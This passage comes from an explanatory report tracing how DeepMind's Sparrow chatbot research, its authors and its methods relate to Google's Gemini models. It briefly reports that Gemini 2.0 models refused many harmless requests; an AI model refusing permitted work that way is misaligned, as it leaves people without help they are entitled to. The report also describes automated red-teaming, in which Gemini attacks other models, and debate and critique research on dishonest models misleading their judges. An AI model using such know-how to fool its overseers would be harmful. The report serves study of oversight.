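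Hassabis may have wanted to step back, Pichai may have wanted somebody else to fix the delays, or both. Like the merger three years earlier, the change seems to have made official something that was already happening. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of Gemini "for a while", and one engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

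It also revived the argument about independence. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) described a shift of leadership away from London, and three engineers told Nolan the same. They said the laboratory was losing some of its separation from Google without its own chief executive. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California. The spokesperson said Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

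The reporting lines favour the engineers. Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, would have to defend the laboratory in a dispute with Google, but he is also Google's chief AI architect and so now holds a senior post on each side. The spokesperson promised autonomy in choosing research topics, but that would not give Kavukcuoglu control over how Google uses the results.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May some of the London staff began trying to form a union, partly to regain a say in such decisions, and Google declined to recognise it voluntarily. These events show that many of the people who build Gemini felt they had little control over its use, though they don't prove that DeepMind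 would have blocked the contract if it had stayed separate.

Outside commentators differed on the new arrangement. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, wrote of DeepMind's "long term failure", while Google's cloud business was more than doubling its revenue in a year. Siegler, in *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*, thought losing so many famous researchers might eventually help Gemini. Both wrote within days of the announcement, before anyone outside Google could judge the next model.

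### Google DeepMind and Gemini 4 now

In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported Kavukcuoglu as saying that Gemini 4 was close to release. He announced the first version on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Google opened it to everyone on 13 October, according to his second post of the same title (2026). Gemini 4 Neon came out on 18 November and was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) noted. Constantin's *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (2026) reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, about five weeks after Argon's general release.

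Neon scored 61 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, placing third behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a separate index of coding agents, Neon scored 59 running in Google's own coding tool, against 58 for each of Anthropic's two best entries, and cost about half as much per task or less. Google had therefore largely closed the coding gap that its engineers were complaining about in August. The new leadership deserves only part of the credit, because Google had said before the change that it was already training Gemini 4.

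Google has also moved several more AI product teams into Google DeepMind. *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* ("From research laboratory to AI product factory, DeepMind is changing Google"), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in 2026, reviewed a Google DeepMind employee's list of recent releases. Besides the Gemini 4 models, the list included a hosting service for agents, speech tools, a video editor and Genie 4, which generates virtual worlds that people can explore. Because it is a list of product updates, it doesn't show how much basic research continues. But DeepMind published Sparrow in 2022 as a proof of concept with no release date, while Google DeepMind now releases a new model every couple of weeks.

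## Where Sparrow's authors went

Of the 34 people named on the Sparrow paper, 22 are also credited in *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models*, the technical report that Google published with Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. Some of Sparrow's main developers have since left Google. Amelia Glaese, the paper's first author, now oversees research and safety at OpenAI.

### Who worked on Gemini 1.0

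Google's list for Gemini 1.0 has more than 800 names, sorted by role. Leads were responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, and program leads organised the whole effort. Core contributors had a significant impact throughout, while contributors were only partly involved. The names within each role are in random order.

The Sparrow paper also records who did what, so it is possible to compare each person's work on the two projects.

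| Sparrow author | Main work on Sparrow | Role in Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Amelia Glaese | Technical lead; model design, reinforcement learning, rule reward model | Lead, human data |
| Demis Hassabis | Research adviser | Program lead |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Research adviser | Program lead |
| Maja Trebacz | Model design, search, preference reward model, human data | Core contributor |
| Lisa Anne Hendricks | Supervision, evaluation, bias tests, rules | Core contributor |
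| Maribeth Rauh | Reinforcement learning, bias tests, rules | Core contributor |
| Martin Chadwick | Design and ethics of human data collection | Core contributor |
| Phoebe Thacker | Running human data collection | Core contributor |
| Ramona Comanescu | Bias tests, exploratory experiments | Core contributor |
| Fan Yang | Training software | Core contributor (uncertain match) |
| Charlie Chen | Software for running the model | Core contributor |
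| Nicholas Fernando | Project management | Core contributor |
| Boxi Wu | Project management | Core contributor |
| John Aslanides | Reinforcement learning, search, both reward models, rater interface | Contributor |
| Vlad Firoiu | Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, preference reward model | Contributor |
| Jonathan Uesato | Supervised fine-tuning, bias tests | Contributor |
| John Mellor | Human data, evaluation, rules | Contributor |
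| William Isaac | Rules | Contributor |
| Geoffrey Irving | Supervision, search, ethics of human data collection | Contributor |
| Rory Greig | Software for training and running the model | Contributor |
| Doug Fritz | Rater interface | Contributor |
| Jaume Sanchez Elias | Rater interface | Contributor |

These matches are based on names alone. Google lists a "Nick Fernando", who is almost certainly Sparrow's Nicholas Fernando. The match for Fan Yang is less certain because the name appears among both the core contributors and the contributors. Google may have had two people called Fan Yang on the project, or it may have entered one person twice, as the list also repeats a few other names. The match for Charlie Chen is uncertain too, because the name is fairly common. Without the Yang and Chen matches, the count falls to 20. The Gemini list also includes a Ryan Foley, but he shares only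 a surname with Sparrow's project manager, Rachel Foley.

Glaese had the most senior specialist role of the group. Google does not explain what "human data" covered. In the Sparrow paper, the phrase means the choices and judgements that raters made in conversations with the model, so she was probably in charge of collecting similar feedback for Gemini. For Sparrow, she had helped build the software used to collect this feedback, while Trebacz and Nat McAleese took the lead in designing and running the experiments.

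None of Sparrow's authors led the Gemini sub-teams closest to the rest of their work. David Silver and Slav Petrov led fine-tuning, Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser led reinforcement learning techniques, Jilin Chen led safety, and Emily Pitler and Timothy Lillicrap led the work on tools. Someone who had not written the Sparrow paper would probably have had to agree to any use of Sparrow's rules or search method in Gemini.

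Still, Google had plenty of people who could have explained those methods. Four of the five people who built Sparrow's two reward models worked on Gemini: Glaese, Trebacz, Aslanides and Firoiu. So did four of the six who worked on the rules and other social questions.

Glaese and colleagues also thanked 16 people who were not authors, five of whom are on the Gemini list. Richard Ives, who had helped with the legal rules, was a core contributor to Gemini, and Katie Millican, who had helped extract text from web pages, co-led the work on its data. Sparrow's way of adding search to a conversation was similar to one by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, and Lazaridou co-led Gemini's evaluation.

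### The twelve who are missing

McAleese is the most important absentee. He worked on both reward models, reinforcement learning, and search, and he was the only technical lead who was also a supervisor of the project.

The other eleven had a wide range of jobs:

- Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel worked on the rules, and Weidinger also helped design the rating experiments.
- Po-Sen Huang worked on reinforcement learning and the bias tests.
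- Timo Ewalds worked on search and on the software for training and running the model.
- Soňa Mokrá and Richard Green worked on the interface, and Mokrá also helped with the software for data collection.
- Abigail See and Sumanth Dathathri ran exploratory experiments.
- Lucy Campbell-Gillingham helped run the data collection.
- Rachel Foley and Susannah Young managed the project.

Someone absent from the list may still have been at Google, and their work may still have influenced Gemini. Weidinger was first author on a 2021 paper about the risks of language models, which the Gemini 1.0 report cites. Nine other Sparrow authors worked on that paper with her, and they later used its classification of harms to choose Sparrow's rules. Google also published a longer list of Gemini contributors, which included Weidinger, and thanked Young separately.

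### Gemini 2.5

At least 13 of Sparrow's authors were still connected with Gemini when Google published its credits for Gemini 2.5 in July 2025. They were Aslanides, Chadwick, Charlie Chen, Comanescu, Fernando, Fritz, Green, Hassabis, Hendricks, Huang, Kavukcuoglu, Sanchez Elias and Yang. Green and Huang had not been on the first list.

Google credits more than 3,000 people with Gemini 2.5, in random order and without roles. Readers can learn less from a name than they could in 2023, when they could tell core contributors from people who were partly involved. The longer list also makes it more likely that a match is between two different people with the same name, particularly for names such as Richard Green and Charlie Chen.

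The list also includes developers of rival chatbots, among them Romal Thoppilan, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, three of LaMDA's authors. Kurt Shuster, also listed, was first author on the paper about SeeKeR, a Meta system that wrote its own search queries, as Sparrow did. Any feature Gemini 2.5 shares with Sparrow could have come from any of these projects.

### What a list of contributors can prove

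A list of contributors is good evidence that a person worked on a project, but much weaker evidence about the methods used. Aslanides, for example, worked on reinforcement learning, search, both reward models and the rater interface for Sparrow. Even if he had reused some of that work for Gemini, his name on a list would not show which part.

Some of the overlap would have existed even if Gemini had used none of Sparrow's methods. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind and Kavukcuoglu led its research, so both would have been on Gemini's author list. Project managers and interface developers can also work on a new model without bringing a training method from the old one.

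The paper on Chinchilla, the language model underlying Sparrow, had 22 authors, and 14 of them (64%) are on the Gemini 1.0 list. The figure for Sparrow is 65%, so its authors were about as likely to join Gemini as the people who built the underlying model. Google seems to have put much of DeepMind's language-model staff on Gemini, as Dean suggested when he explained the name.

Chinchilla also supplied more of Gemini's top technical leads than Sparrow did. Oriol Vinyals was one of Gemini's two overall technical leads. Sebastian Borgeaud co-led work on text, Millican on data, Tom Hennigan on infrastructure, and Eliza Rutherford on operations. Apart from the two program leads, Glaese was the only Sparrow author in a comparable position.

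The Gemini 1.0 author list would probably look much the same whether Google had adopted Sparrow's rules or dropped them completely. But if Google left out some of Sparrow's methods, the list makes it less likely that it did so because everyone who understood them had left.

### Glaese and rule-based rewards at OpenAI

Glaese, who also uses the name Mia, had moved to OpenAI by 2024. That year she co-authored two tests for language models. SimpleQA measures how accurately a model answers short factual questions, and SWE-bench Verified measures how well it fixes problems in real software. Google later used both to evaluate Gemini 2.5.

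SimpleQA is the closer of the two to her work on Sparrow. Sparrow's researchers had checked its facts by hand, which was slow and left room for judgement, while SimpleQA's questions have short, fixed answers that are easier to mark. But Google ran the test without search, so it measured what Gemini could answer from memory, not whether Gemini could find and use good evidence.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Glaese and made her vice president of research and safety, a new position. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to her. The Next Web took these details from Wired. Gizmodo, also relying on Wired, described her as a vice president and head of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

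Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Josh Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, had resigned a few days earlier. According to The Next Web, the reorganisation was the second in less than two years to place OpenAI's safety organisation under a research leader. Glaese can now make safety part of a model's development from the start. But she is also responsible for research progress, so if that conflicts with safety, the safety teams have no separate leader of equal rank to argue their case.

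Heidecke had worked on rule-based rewards, which are close to one of Sparrow's main ideas. He co-wrote *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 OpenAI paper, with Mu, Helyar and others. In their method, a language model checks whether short statements about a reply are true, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A formula turns the results into a score, which is added to the ordinary reward during reinforcement learning. Sparrow's training also added a score for following rules to a score for human preferences.

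The main difference is that Sparrow's rule reward model learned from conversations that people had held and judged, whereas Mu and colleagues relied mostly on an AI model's judgements. Using an AI judge makes rules easier to change, because developers don't need to collect thousands of new ratings, but the judge's mistakes can become part of the reward.

No Sparrow author worked on that paper, though it discusses Sparrow as a related method. OpenAI's researchers could read about Sparrow as easily as Google's could, so they could have learned the idea without hiring its inventors. The paper came out two years before Heidecke's teams began reporting to Glaese, so her appointment is not evidence that she introduced the method.

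### Critiques and debate

Glaese and colleagues called their work on Sparrow "width" because it covered many kinds of harm with separate rules and many topics with web searches. They left "depth" for later. Depth meant getting a model to reason through a problem in steps that people could inspect, and using debate and dialogue to help people notice when it broke a rule. Some of Sparrow's authors worked on depth after leaving Google.

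McAleese and Trebacz went to OpenAI. In June 2024 they and four colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, with McAleese as first author. Trebacz had been a core contributor to Gemini six months earlier.

The paper addresses the problem that raters in RLHF can be wrong, which Sparrow's web excerpts were also meant to reduce. Excerpts often don't help with computer code, so McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques pointing out possible mistakes. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers knew where those errors were. People then compared critiques, and the researchers used the comparisons for RLHF.

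People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone and found about as many real bugs. This is an example of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well unaided. A confident critique can still persuade a rater of something false, as Sparrow's excerpts could.

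Irving had been working on a related idea since before Sparrow. In 2018 he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which made the better case. They hoped a false argument would be easier to expose than to defend. The Sparrow paper mentions debate as a possible next step, but also cites an experiment in which a single round of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

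By 2024 Irving had joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist and continued to work on debate. In 2025 he published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* with Buhl, Pfau and Hilton. The paper sets out how a developer might use debate in training to argue that an AI system is safe to deploy, and identifies the research problems that would have to be solved before the argument could hold.

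## Which of Sparrow's methods can be seen in Gemini

Google cites DeepMind's work on Sparrow and GopherCite for two parts of Gemini. It cites the GopherCite paper for training the model to answer from sources supplied with a question, and the Sparrow paper as the source of a set of bias tests. Gemini also has written policies, adversarial testing and a safety score in its reinforcement learning. These resemble parts of Sparrow, but Google could have got them from LaMDA or from other companies.

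Google published the Gemini 1.0 report in December 2023 and later released a revision with a much fuller account of post-training. The first version cites GopherCite but not Sparrow. The revision also cites Sparrow, but for the bias tests, not a training method. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), the technical report on a later generation of models, mentions neither paper in its descriptions of post-training, search and safety training.

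Google had at least three other places to find similar ideas:

- **LaMDA**, its own chatbot, had written safety objectives and could look things up with a search tool.
- **InstructGPT** is OpenAI's name for the fine-tuned GPT-3 models of Ouyang and colleagues, whose three-step method became the standard form of RLHF.
- **Constitutional AI** is a method that Anthropic published in December 2022, three months after the Sparrow paper. A model criticises and rewrites its own replies to fit a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then also picks the less harmful of two replies, in place of a human rater.

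In the table, "documented" means Google cites Sparrow or GopherCite for that part. "Similar" means Gemini has something comparable that could have come from elsewhere. "No public trace" means the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports describe nothing like it for the chatbot.

| Part of Sparrow | Closest match in Gemini | Other possible sources | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Safety policies and about 20 types of harm | LaMDA, Google's product policies, Constitutional AI | Similar |
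| Probing one rule at a time | Harmful queries written for each type of harm | LaMDA, Anthropic's assistant | Similar |
| Separate rule reward model | A safety score; later, a model that grades replies against written criteria | Constitutional AI, OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Similar |
| Answering from a source and citing it | Training to answer from supplied text | Other research on citation | Documented, through GopherCite |
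| Searching the web | Training to use Google Search | LaMDA's search tool | Similar |
| Reranking replies with and without search | None | None needed | No public trace |
| Reinforcement learning on combined rewards | Weighted scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety | InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant | Similar |
| Bias tests | The same tests, set up in the same way | None needed | Documented |
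| Debate (proposed, not built) | None | None needed | No public trace |

### How Google trained Gemini 1.0

After the first stage of training, Google made one version of Gemini for its chatbot and another for outside developers. The revised report sets out four steps for both:

1. Google collected prompts that resembled real requests, including single questions and longer conversations. Some came from outside suppliers, and models wrote others.
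2. It fine-tuned the model on examples of good replies. Experts wrote some of these, and models wrote others, which people sometimes corrected.
3. People compared several replies to a prompt or rated single replies. Google trained a reward model on their judgements, which covered safety, factuality and creativity among other things.
4. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. Google then collected more feedback and improved the reward model, and the two continued to improve in turn.

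Sparrow's developers had used much the same cycle, but OpenAI and Anthropic had too. Google cites InstructGPT for the fine-tuning and Anthropic's assistant for the reinforcement learning.

Google decided how much text to train the largest Gemini models on by following Hoffmann and colleagues' research on Chinchilla, the language model underneath Sparrow. This is good evidence that DeepMind's work influenced Gemini, but it is unrelated to the methods that turned Chinchilla into a chatbot.

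### From 23 rules to a list of policies

For Gemini 1.0, Google wrote policies on subjects such as child safety, hate speech, harassment and factual accuracy, and used them to judge whether a model was ready to launch. For training, it drew up a list of about 20 types of harm but gave only a few examples, such as hate speech and suggesting dangerous behaviour. The similarity in number to Sparrow's 23 rules is probably a coincidence. Sparrow's rules were short sentences for a rater to apply, and eight of them dealt with posing as human or with being helpful.

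In *Gemini 2.5*, Google lists six kinds of content the model should not produce: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Google also says the model should help the user whenever it can do so without breaking a policy, and should not assume the user meant harm when it has to refuse.

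The restriction on medical advice narrowed considerably between Sparrow and Gemini 2.5. One of Sparrow's rules prohibited all medical advice. In the first Gemini report, Google also listed "providing medical advice" as a type of harm, but it changed the phrase to "providing ungrounded medical advice" in the revision. By Gemini 2.5, the policy prohibited only advice that goes against the medical consensus. Under that wording, Gemini could suggest a common painkiller to someone with a bad back, as long as the suggestion was consistent with that consensus.

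The narrower policy makes sense for a chatbot that searches the web. Search had made Sparrow's rule against medical advice harder to keep, and Google resolved that conflict by allowing well-supported answers. It also put some of the responsibility on users by warning them in Gemini's privacy notice not to rely on the chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice, the three kinds that Sparrow's rules had prohibited. Google still named medical advice, along with harassment, as an area where Gemini 1.0 had particular room for improvement.

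Google attributes the Gemini 2.5 policies to its standard framework for generative AI, not to Sparrow. Both projects also drew on Weidinger's 2021 paper about the risks of language models, so their lists would overlap even if neither project had copied the other.

Google's account of these policies also helps show what became of DeepMind's internal review after the merger. By December 2023, Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviewed "projects, papers and collaborations", as DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee had done. The council set targets for Gemini's safety tests, for example on child safety. By the time of Gemini 2.5, it also reviewed test results and informed decisions about release. However independent the council was, it judged projects by its parent company's standards, Google's AI Principles.

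### Looking for broken rules

Sparrow's developers searched for failures one rule at a time, while Google organised its search for Gemini 1.0 by harm type. Policy experts and engineers wrote queries likely to produce each type of harm, and language models generated more from keywords. Researchers then tried the queries on Gemini, compared its replies side by side, and wrote new training examples for the areas where it did badly.

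The use of keywords closely matches how Sparrow's developers got Chinchilla to generate hostile questions. But neither Gemini report describes asking ordinary raters to spend a whole conversation trying to make the chatbot break a single rule, which was the distinctive part of Sparrow's method.

Google employees held adversarial conversations with Gemini Advanced, the chatbot that ran on the Ultra model. According to the revised report, 164 testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Sparrow's raters had produced about ten times as many, although Google also collected over 100,000 ratings in separate safety tests.

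The closest match to Sparrow's practice of asking raters about one thing at a time is a test of how well Gemini followed instructions, rather than a safety test. Google gave raters a complex prompt, a reply and a list of the prompt's separate instructions, and asked whether the reply followed each one. Gemini Advanced followed 87% of the individual instructions, but only 54% of its replies followed all of them. A single overall verdict would have hidden that difference, and Sparrow's developers had given a similar reason for judging rules separately. However, the instructions in Google's test came from the user's prompt, while Sparrow's rules were a fixed set.

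By Gemini 2.5, Google had automated much of its adversarial testing. Some Gemini models attacked a target model, and others judged whether the target's reply broke a policy or was unhelpful. The judges' scores served as the attackers' reward, so the attackers got better at finding faults. People wrote some of the policies the judges applied, and Gemini wrote others for people to review. Google reports that this produced thousands of useful examples an hour for each area it tested. At that rate, one day of testing produces more examples than Sparrow's raters did in the whole project.

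| Model | Replies with dangerous content under automated attack | Unhelpful replies under automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |

These rates are not comparable with Sparrow's 8%, because Google used programs trained to succeed at attacking Gemini, while Sparrow was attacked by people. The drop between the two Gemini models is more informative, because Google tested both the same way.

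One of the three papers Google cites for this approach is connected to Sparrow. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, including Sparrow developers Glaese, McAleese, Aslanides and Irving, wrote it in 2022 about using one language model to find harmful behaviour in another. Google therefore credits Sparrow's developers for work on automated attacks, but not for the human probing in the Sparrow paper.

### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

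Sparrow had separate reward models for preferences and rules. In the first Gemini report, Google describes a "multi-headed reward model", meaning a single network with several outputs. It combined scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety in a weighted sum, which in its simplest form would be:

R = w_h × r_help + w_f × r_fact + w_s × r_safe

Each r is one of the three scores, and each w is the importance that Google gave it. Google did not publish the weights.

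Sparrow's separate models shared most of their layers, so they differed less from Gemini 1.0's single network with several outputs than it may seem. The more important difference is that Sparrow's rule reward model took the text of each rule as input. Google describes only a general safety score for Gemini 1.0 and doesn't indicate that the reward model was given a policy to apply.

The two designs also differ in how much each harm counts as the list of harms grows. Sparrow's reward included the average of its rule scores, so each rule counted for less as more were added. If a reply's score on one rule fell by 3.5, the reward would fall by 3.5 / 3 = 1.17 with three rules, but by only 3.5 / 23 = 0.15 with 23. With a single safety score and a hypothetical weight of 0.5, a fall of 3.5 in that score would lower Gemini's reward by 1.75, however many types of harm Google had listed. Each harm would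 keep its full effect only if the safety score reacted as strongly to rare harms as to common ones, and Google has published nothing that shows whether it does.

The revised report's account of post-training omits the sentence about a multi-headed model. Google instead describes adding people's preferences about safety to the data for "the overall RL reward model". Google may have changed its method or only its description. If it trained one reward model on all the feedback, its approach was closer to the one used for Anthropic's early assistant than to Sparrow's. Google cites Anthropic and LaMDA for the general idea of balancing safety, factuality and creativity.

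By Gemini 2.5, the reward came from both a reward model trained on human preferences and what Google calls a Critic, a language model prompted to grade replies against written criteria. The design had moved back towards Sparrow's in one respect, because the Critic, like Sparrow's rule reward model, was given the text of the standard it applied. Unlike Sparrow's model, the Critic needed no new human data, and developers could change its criteria by rewriting the prompt.

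That makes the Critic more like Constitutional AI and the rule-based rewards that OpenAI described in 2024. It shares their main weakness, which is that an AI judge's mistakes can become part of the reward, but it is not limited by how many rules a rater can keep in mind.

### How much the reinforcement learning mattered

Sparrow's developers applied rule scores mainly through reinforcement learning, while Google put much of Gemini's safety work into the earlier step of supervised fine-tuning. Google gave a language model versions of its content policies as "constitutions", had the model revise replies and choose between them, and fine-tuned Gemini on the results. It described this procedure as "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI for both Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5. In Gemini Pro, the procedure removed most of the harmful text Google had identified, and replies did not become noticeably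 less helpful.

A later experiment suggests that this step mattered most. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a version of Gemini that had completed only the first stage of training and fine-tuned it on Gemini's usual examples. Most of the safety-related behaviour they studied seemed to come from those two stages, not from reinforcement learning. The result surprised the researchers, who warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

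If they are right, a rule score in Gemini's reinforcement learning would explain little of how safely Gemini behaves, even if Google had copied the score from Sparrow. The experiment doesn't rule out that Sparrow influenced the fine-tuning examples, since people who had worked on its rules could have helped write or choose them, but Google credits Anthropic for that part of the method.

Safety training also made some Gemini models too cautious. Google found that its 2.0 models broke policies less often than its 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests, so it trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less. On Google's automated measure, 2.5 Pro was 14.8% more helpful than 1.5 Pro, while policy violations in English fell by only 0.9% and those involving images rose by 1.8%. Google's reviewers judged the violations to be false alarms or not serious. Sparrow's developers had also seen helpfulness and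 safety conflict, when a version trained only to please raters broke more rules.

### The factuality tests

In both versions of the Gemini 1.0 report, Google describes training Gemini for three kinds of accuracy. Gemini was not to make things up when a user asked a factual question without supplying a source, and it was to stay faithful to any source the user did supply. If a question had no good answer, for instance because it rested on a false premise, Gemini was to admit that it could not answer.

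Google compared Gemini Pro with a version that had all of the fine-tuning except the factuality training. People checked the answers for the first two kinds of accuracy, and software checked the third.

| What Google measured | First report, before and after | Revised report, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with factual errors, no source supplied | 7.9% → 3.4% | 6.7% → 3.8% |
| Faithfulness to a supplied source | 40.2% → 59.7% | 40.2% → 60.0% |
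| Admitting that a question had no good answer | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 69.3% |

In both reports Google says the error rate halved. It fell by 57% in the first set of figures and by 43% in the second. Google doesn't explain why the figures changed. The revised table specifies the developers' version of Gemini Pro, so the difference may come from a different version of the model.

Google cites GopherCite when describing how it trained Gemini to use supplied sources. One task was to answer a question from snippets of text and give detailed citations, which Google describes as "akin to" the work of Menick and colleagues. This is the clearest link between Sparrow's use of evidence and Gemini's training. The phrase shows that Google recognised a resemblance, but not that it reused GopherCite's data or software. Google also cites a second paper alongside GopherCite, by Peng and colleagues at other institutions.

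GopherCite could also decline to answer, but its reward model's score determined when it did so, whereas Google trained Gemini itself to recognise questions it could not answer. Gemini still failed to recognise about three in ten questions in a set chosen because they had no good answer.

In these tests, Gemini answered without web search, which Sparrow's approach to accuracy had depended on. In the first report, Google wrote only that search and other tools "purportedly could boost factuality", again citing GopherCite. The wording was cautious for a result from Google's own laboratory, especially since several people who wrote the GopherCite paper were working on Gemini.

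### Searching the web

The revised report adds an experiment with search. Google fine-tuned an early version of Gemini Pro to use search and programming as tools, and compared it with the same model without that training. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the score rose from 59.0% to 68.0%. On RealTime QA, which asks about current events, it rose from 39.2% to 70.8%. One would expect a larger gain on RealTime QA, because a model can't have learned about events that happened after its training.

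Sparrow's queries and their results were turns in the conversation, whereas Gemini wrote a short piece of code to call a tool. Gemini then read the result and either called another tool or replied. Because code can combine several tools, it could search for two figures and then calculate the difference between them.

Google went further with Gemini 2.0, which it describes in the *Gemini 2.5* paper as its first family of models trained to call tools such as Google Search "natively". The models learned to write precise queries and combine what they found, with sources. Gemini 2.5 could also search while reasoning, read the results, and send more detailed queries to fill gaps or check its answer.

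This goes well beyond Sparrow, which could use only one excerpt per reply. Both involve training a model to write its own search queries, but LaMDA had learned to use a search tool before Sparrow, and Google would have wanted to connect its chatbot to its search engine anyway.

### What users see

Instead of showing an excerpt as Sparrow did, Google's products took two other approaches.

In September 2023, Google added a button to Bard for checking its answers. When a user pressed it, Google searched for web pages related to statements in the finished answer. It marked a statement green if it found similar content, and orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. The user could then open a link to read what Google had found.

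Gemini's "grounding" in Google Search happens earlier. The model searches before or while it writes and uses the results in its answer. Google then links parts of the answer to the pages that support them.

| | When the search takes place | What the user sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Before the reply | An excerpt from the page | Training, with raters who saw the excerpts |
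| Bard's checking button | After the reply, on request | Coloured statements with links | Product design |
| Gemini's grounding | Before or during the reply | Links to pages | Training for the search, product design for most of the display |

Bard's button could help a user catch a mistake, but it didn't make Bard's first answer more accurate, because the search ran only after the answer was written. A matching page also doesn't prove that a statement is true, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull showed.

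Grounding is closer to Sparrow because the model has read the source before answering. But Gemini's answers are harder to check, because the user has to open a link and find the right passage, whereas Sparrow showed a few sentences from the source on the same screen as its answer. In this respect Gemini is closer to LaMDA, which gave only a web address.

One reason to use links is that a long answer may depend on several pages, and an excerpt from each would make it hard to read. Links also send visitors to publishers, which was one of Google's worries about chatbots before it released Bard. But Sparrow's raters also relied on the excerpts during training, and Google has not said whether people who rate Gemini's answers see the pages it used.

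### Choosing among several replies

Google describes nothing like Sparrow's reranking of eight replies for the Gemini chatbot.

Google did use related techniques elsewhere. To prepare examples for safety fine-tuning, it had a model choose among several candidate replies. AlphaCode 2, a system built on Gemini to solve programming problems, wrote a huge number of programs and used a version of Gemini Pro to pick the most promising. On the MMLU exam questions, Google had Gemini Ultra answer each question up to 32 times and took the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Extra attempts are worth the cost in a programming contest or a benchmark, but Google would have had to pay for them on every message from millions of users.

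Later Gemini models use extra computing differently. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with reinforcement learning to "think" by generating a long intermediate text before its answer. The model controls the length of this text, and developers can set a limit. Sparrow's eight replies were generated separately, so a good idea in one could not improve another. A thinking model can correct an error or start a search partway through. This also removed the main reason to generate replies with and without evidence and compare them, since the model can select whether to search as it works.

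### Debate between models

In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues suggested debate as a future step, with models arguing for and against their own earlier outputs. This might help people judge answers that no single excerpt could confirm or refute.

Google DeepMind continued to study debate after the merger. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed the theoretical problem that a dishonest debater might make an argument too complicated for an honest one to refute with a practical amount of computing. They designed forms of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent has vastly more. The proofs apply to idealised debaters and judges, so they don't establish how real models would behave.

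Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested real models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Two copies of a strong model argued for different answers to a question, and a weaker model, standing in for a human judge, chose between the answers. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and with letting the weaker model answer alone.

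Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but on other tasks this second comparison gave mixed results. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, which is encouraging because debate would be dangerous if better arguers were just better at misleading people. But the judges were language models, not people, and the researchers prompted the debaters without training them to debate.

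Google DeepMind still included debate in its plans in 2025, after Sparrow had ended and Irving had left. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, discusses it as one way to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Neither the Gemini 1.0 report nor *Gemini 2.5* describes using debate in training. The nearest thing is Google's use of models to judge other models, as in the Critic and the automated attacks. But the Critic makes the decision in a person's place, and no model argues the other side. The automated attackers do have an opponent, but they are used to make it fail, not to show a judge which answer is right. Debate also takes more computation than a single grade, because the models have to write several arguments for every judgement. With mixed results so far, a product team has little reason to spend that extra computation.

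### What Google has not published

Much of this comparison depends on what Google chose to include in its reports. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published in December 2025, gives some idea of how much Google left out. The index asks AI companies questions and awards a point for each adequate disclosure. Google, whose answers are covered in CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, scored 5 out of 20 on the questions about training data.

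It earned points for explaining how websites can opt out of its data collection, how it tells users that it may train on their data, which models produce its synthetic data and what that data is for, and why it filters data. It got none for the amount, languages or origin of the data.

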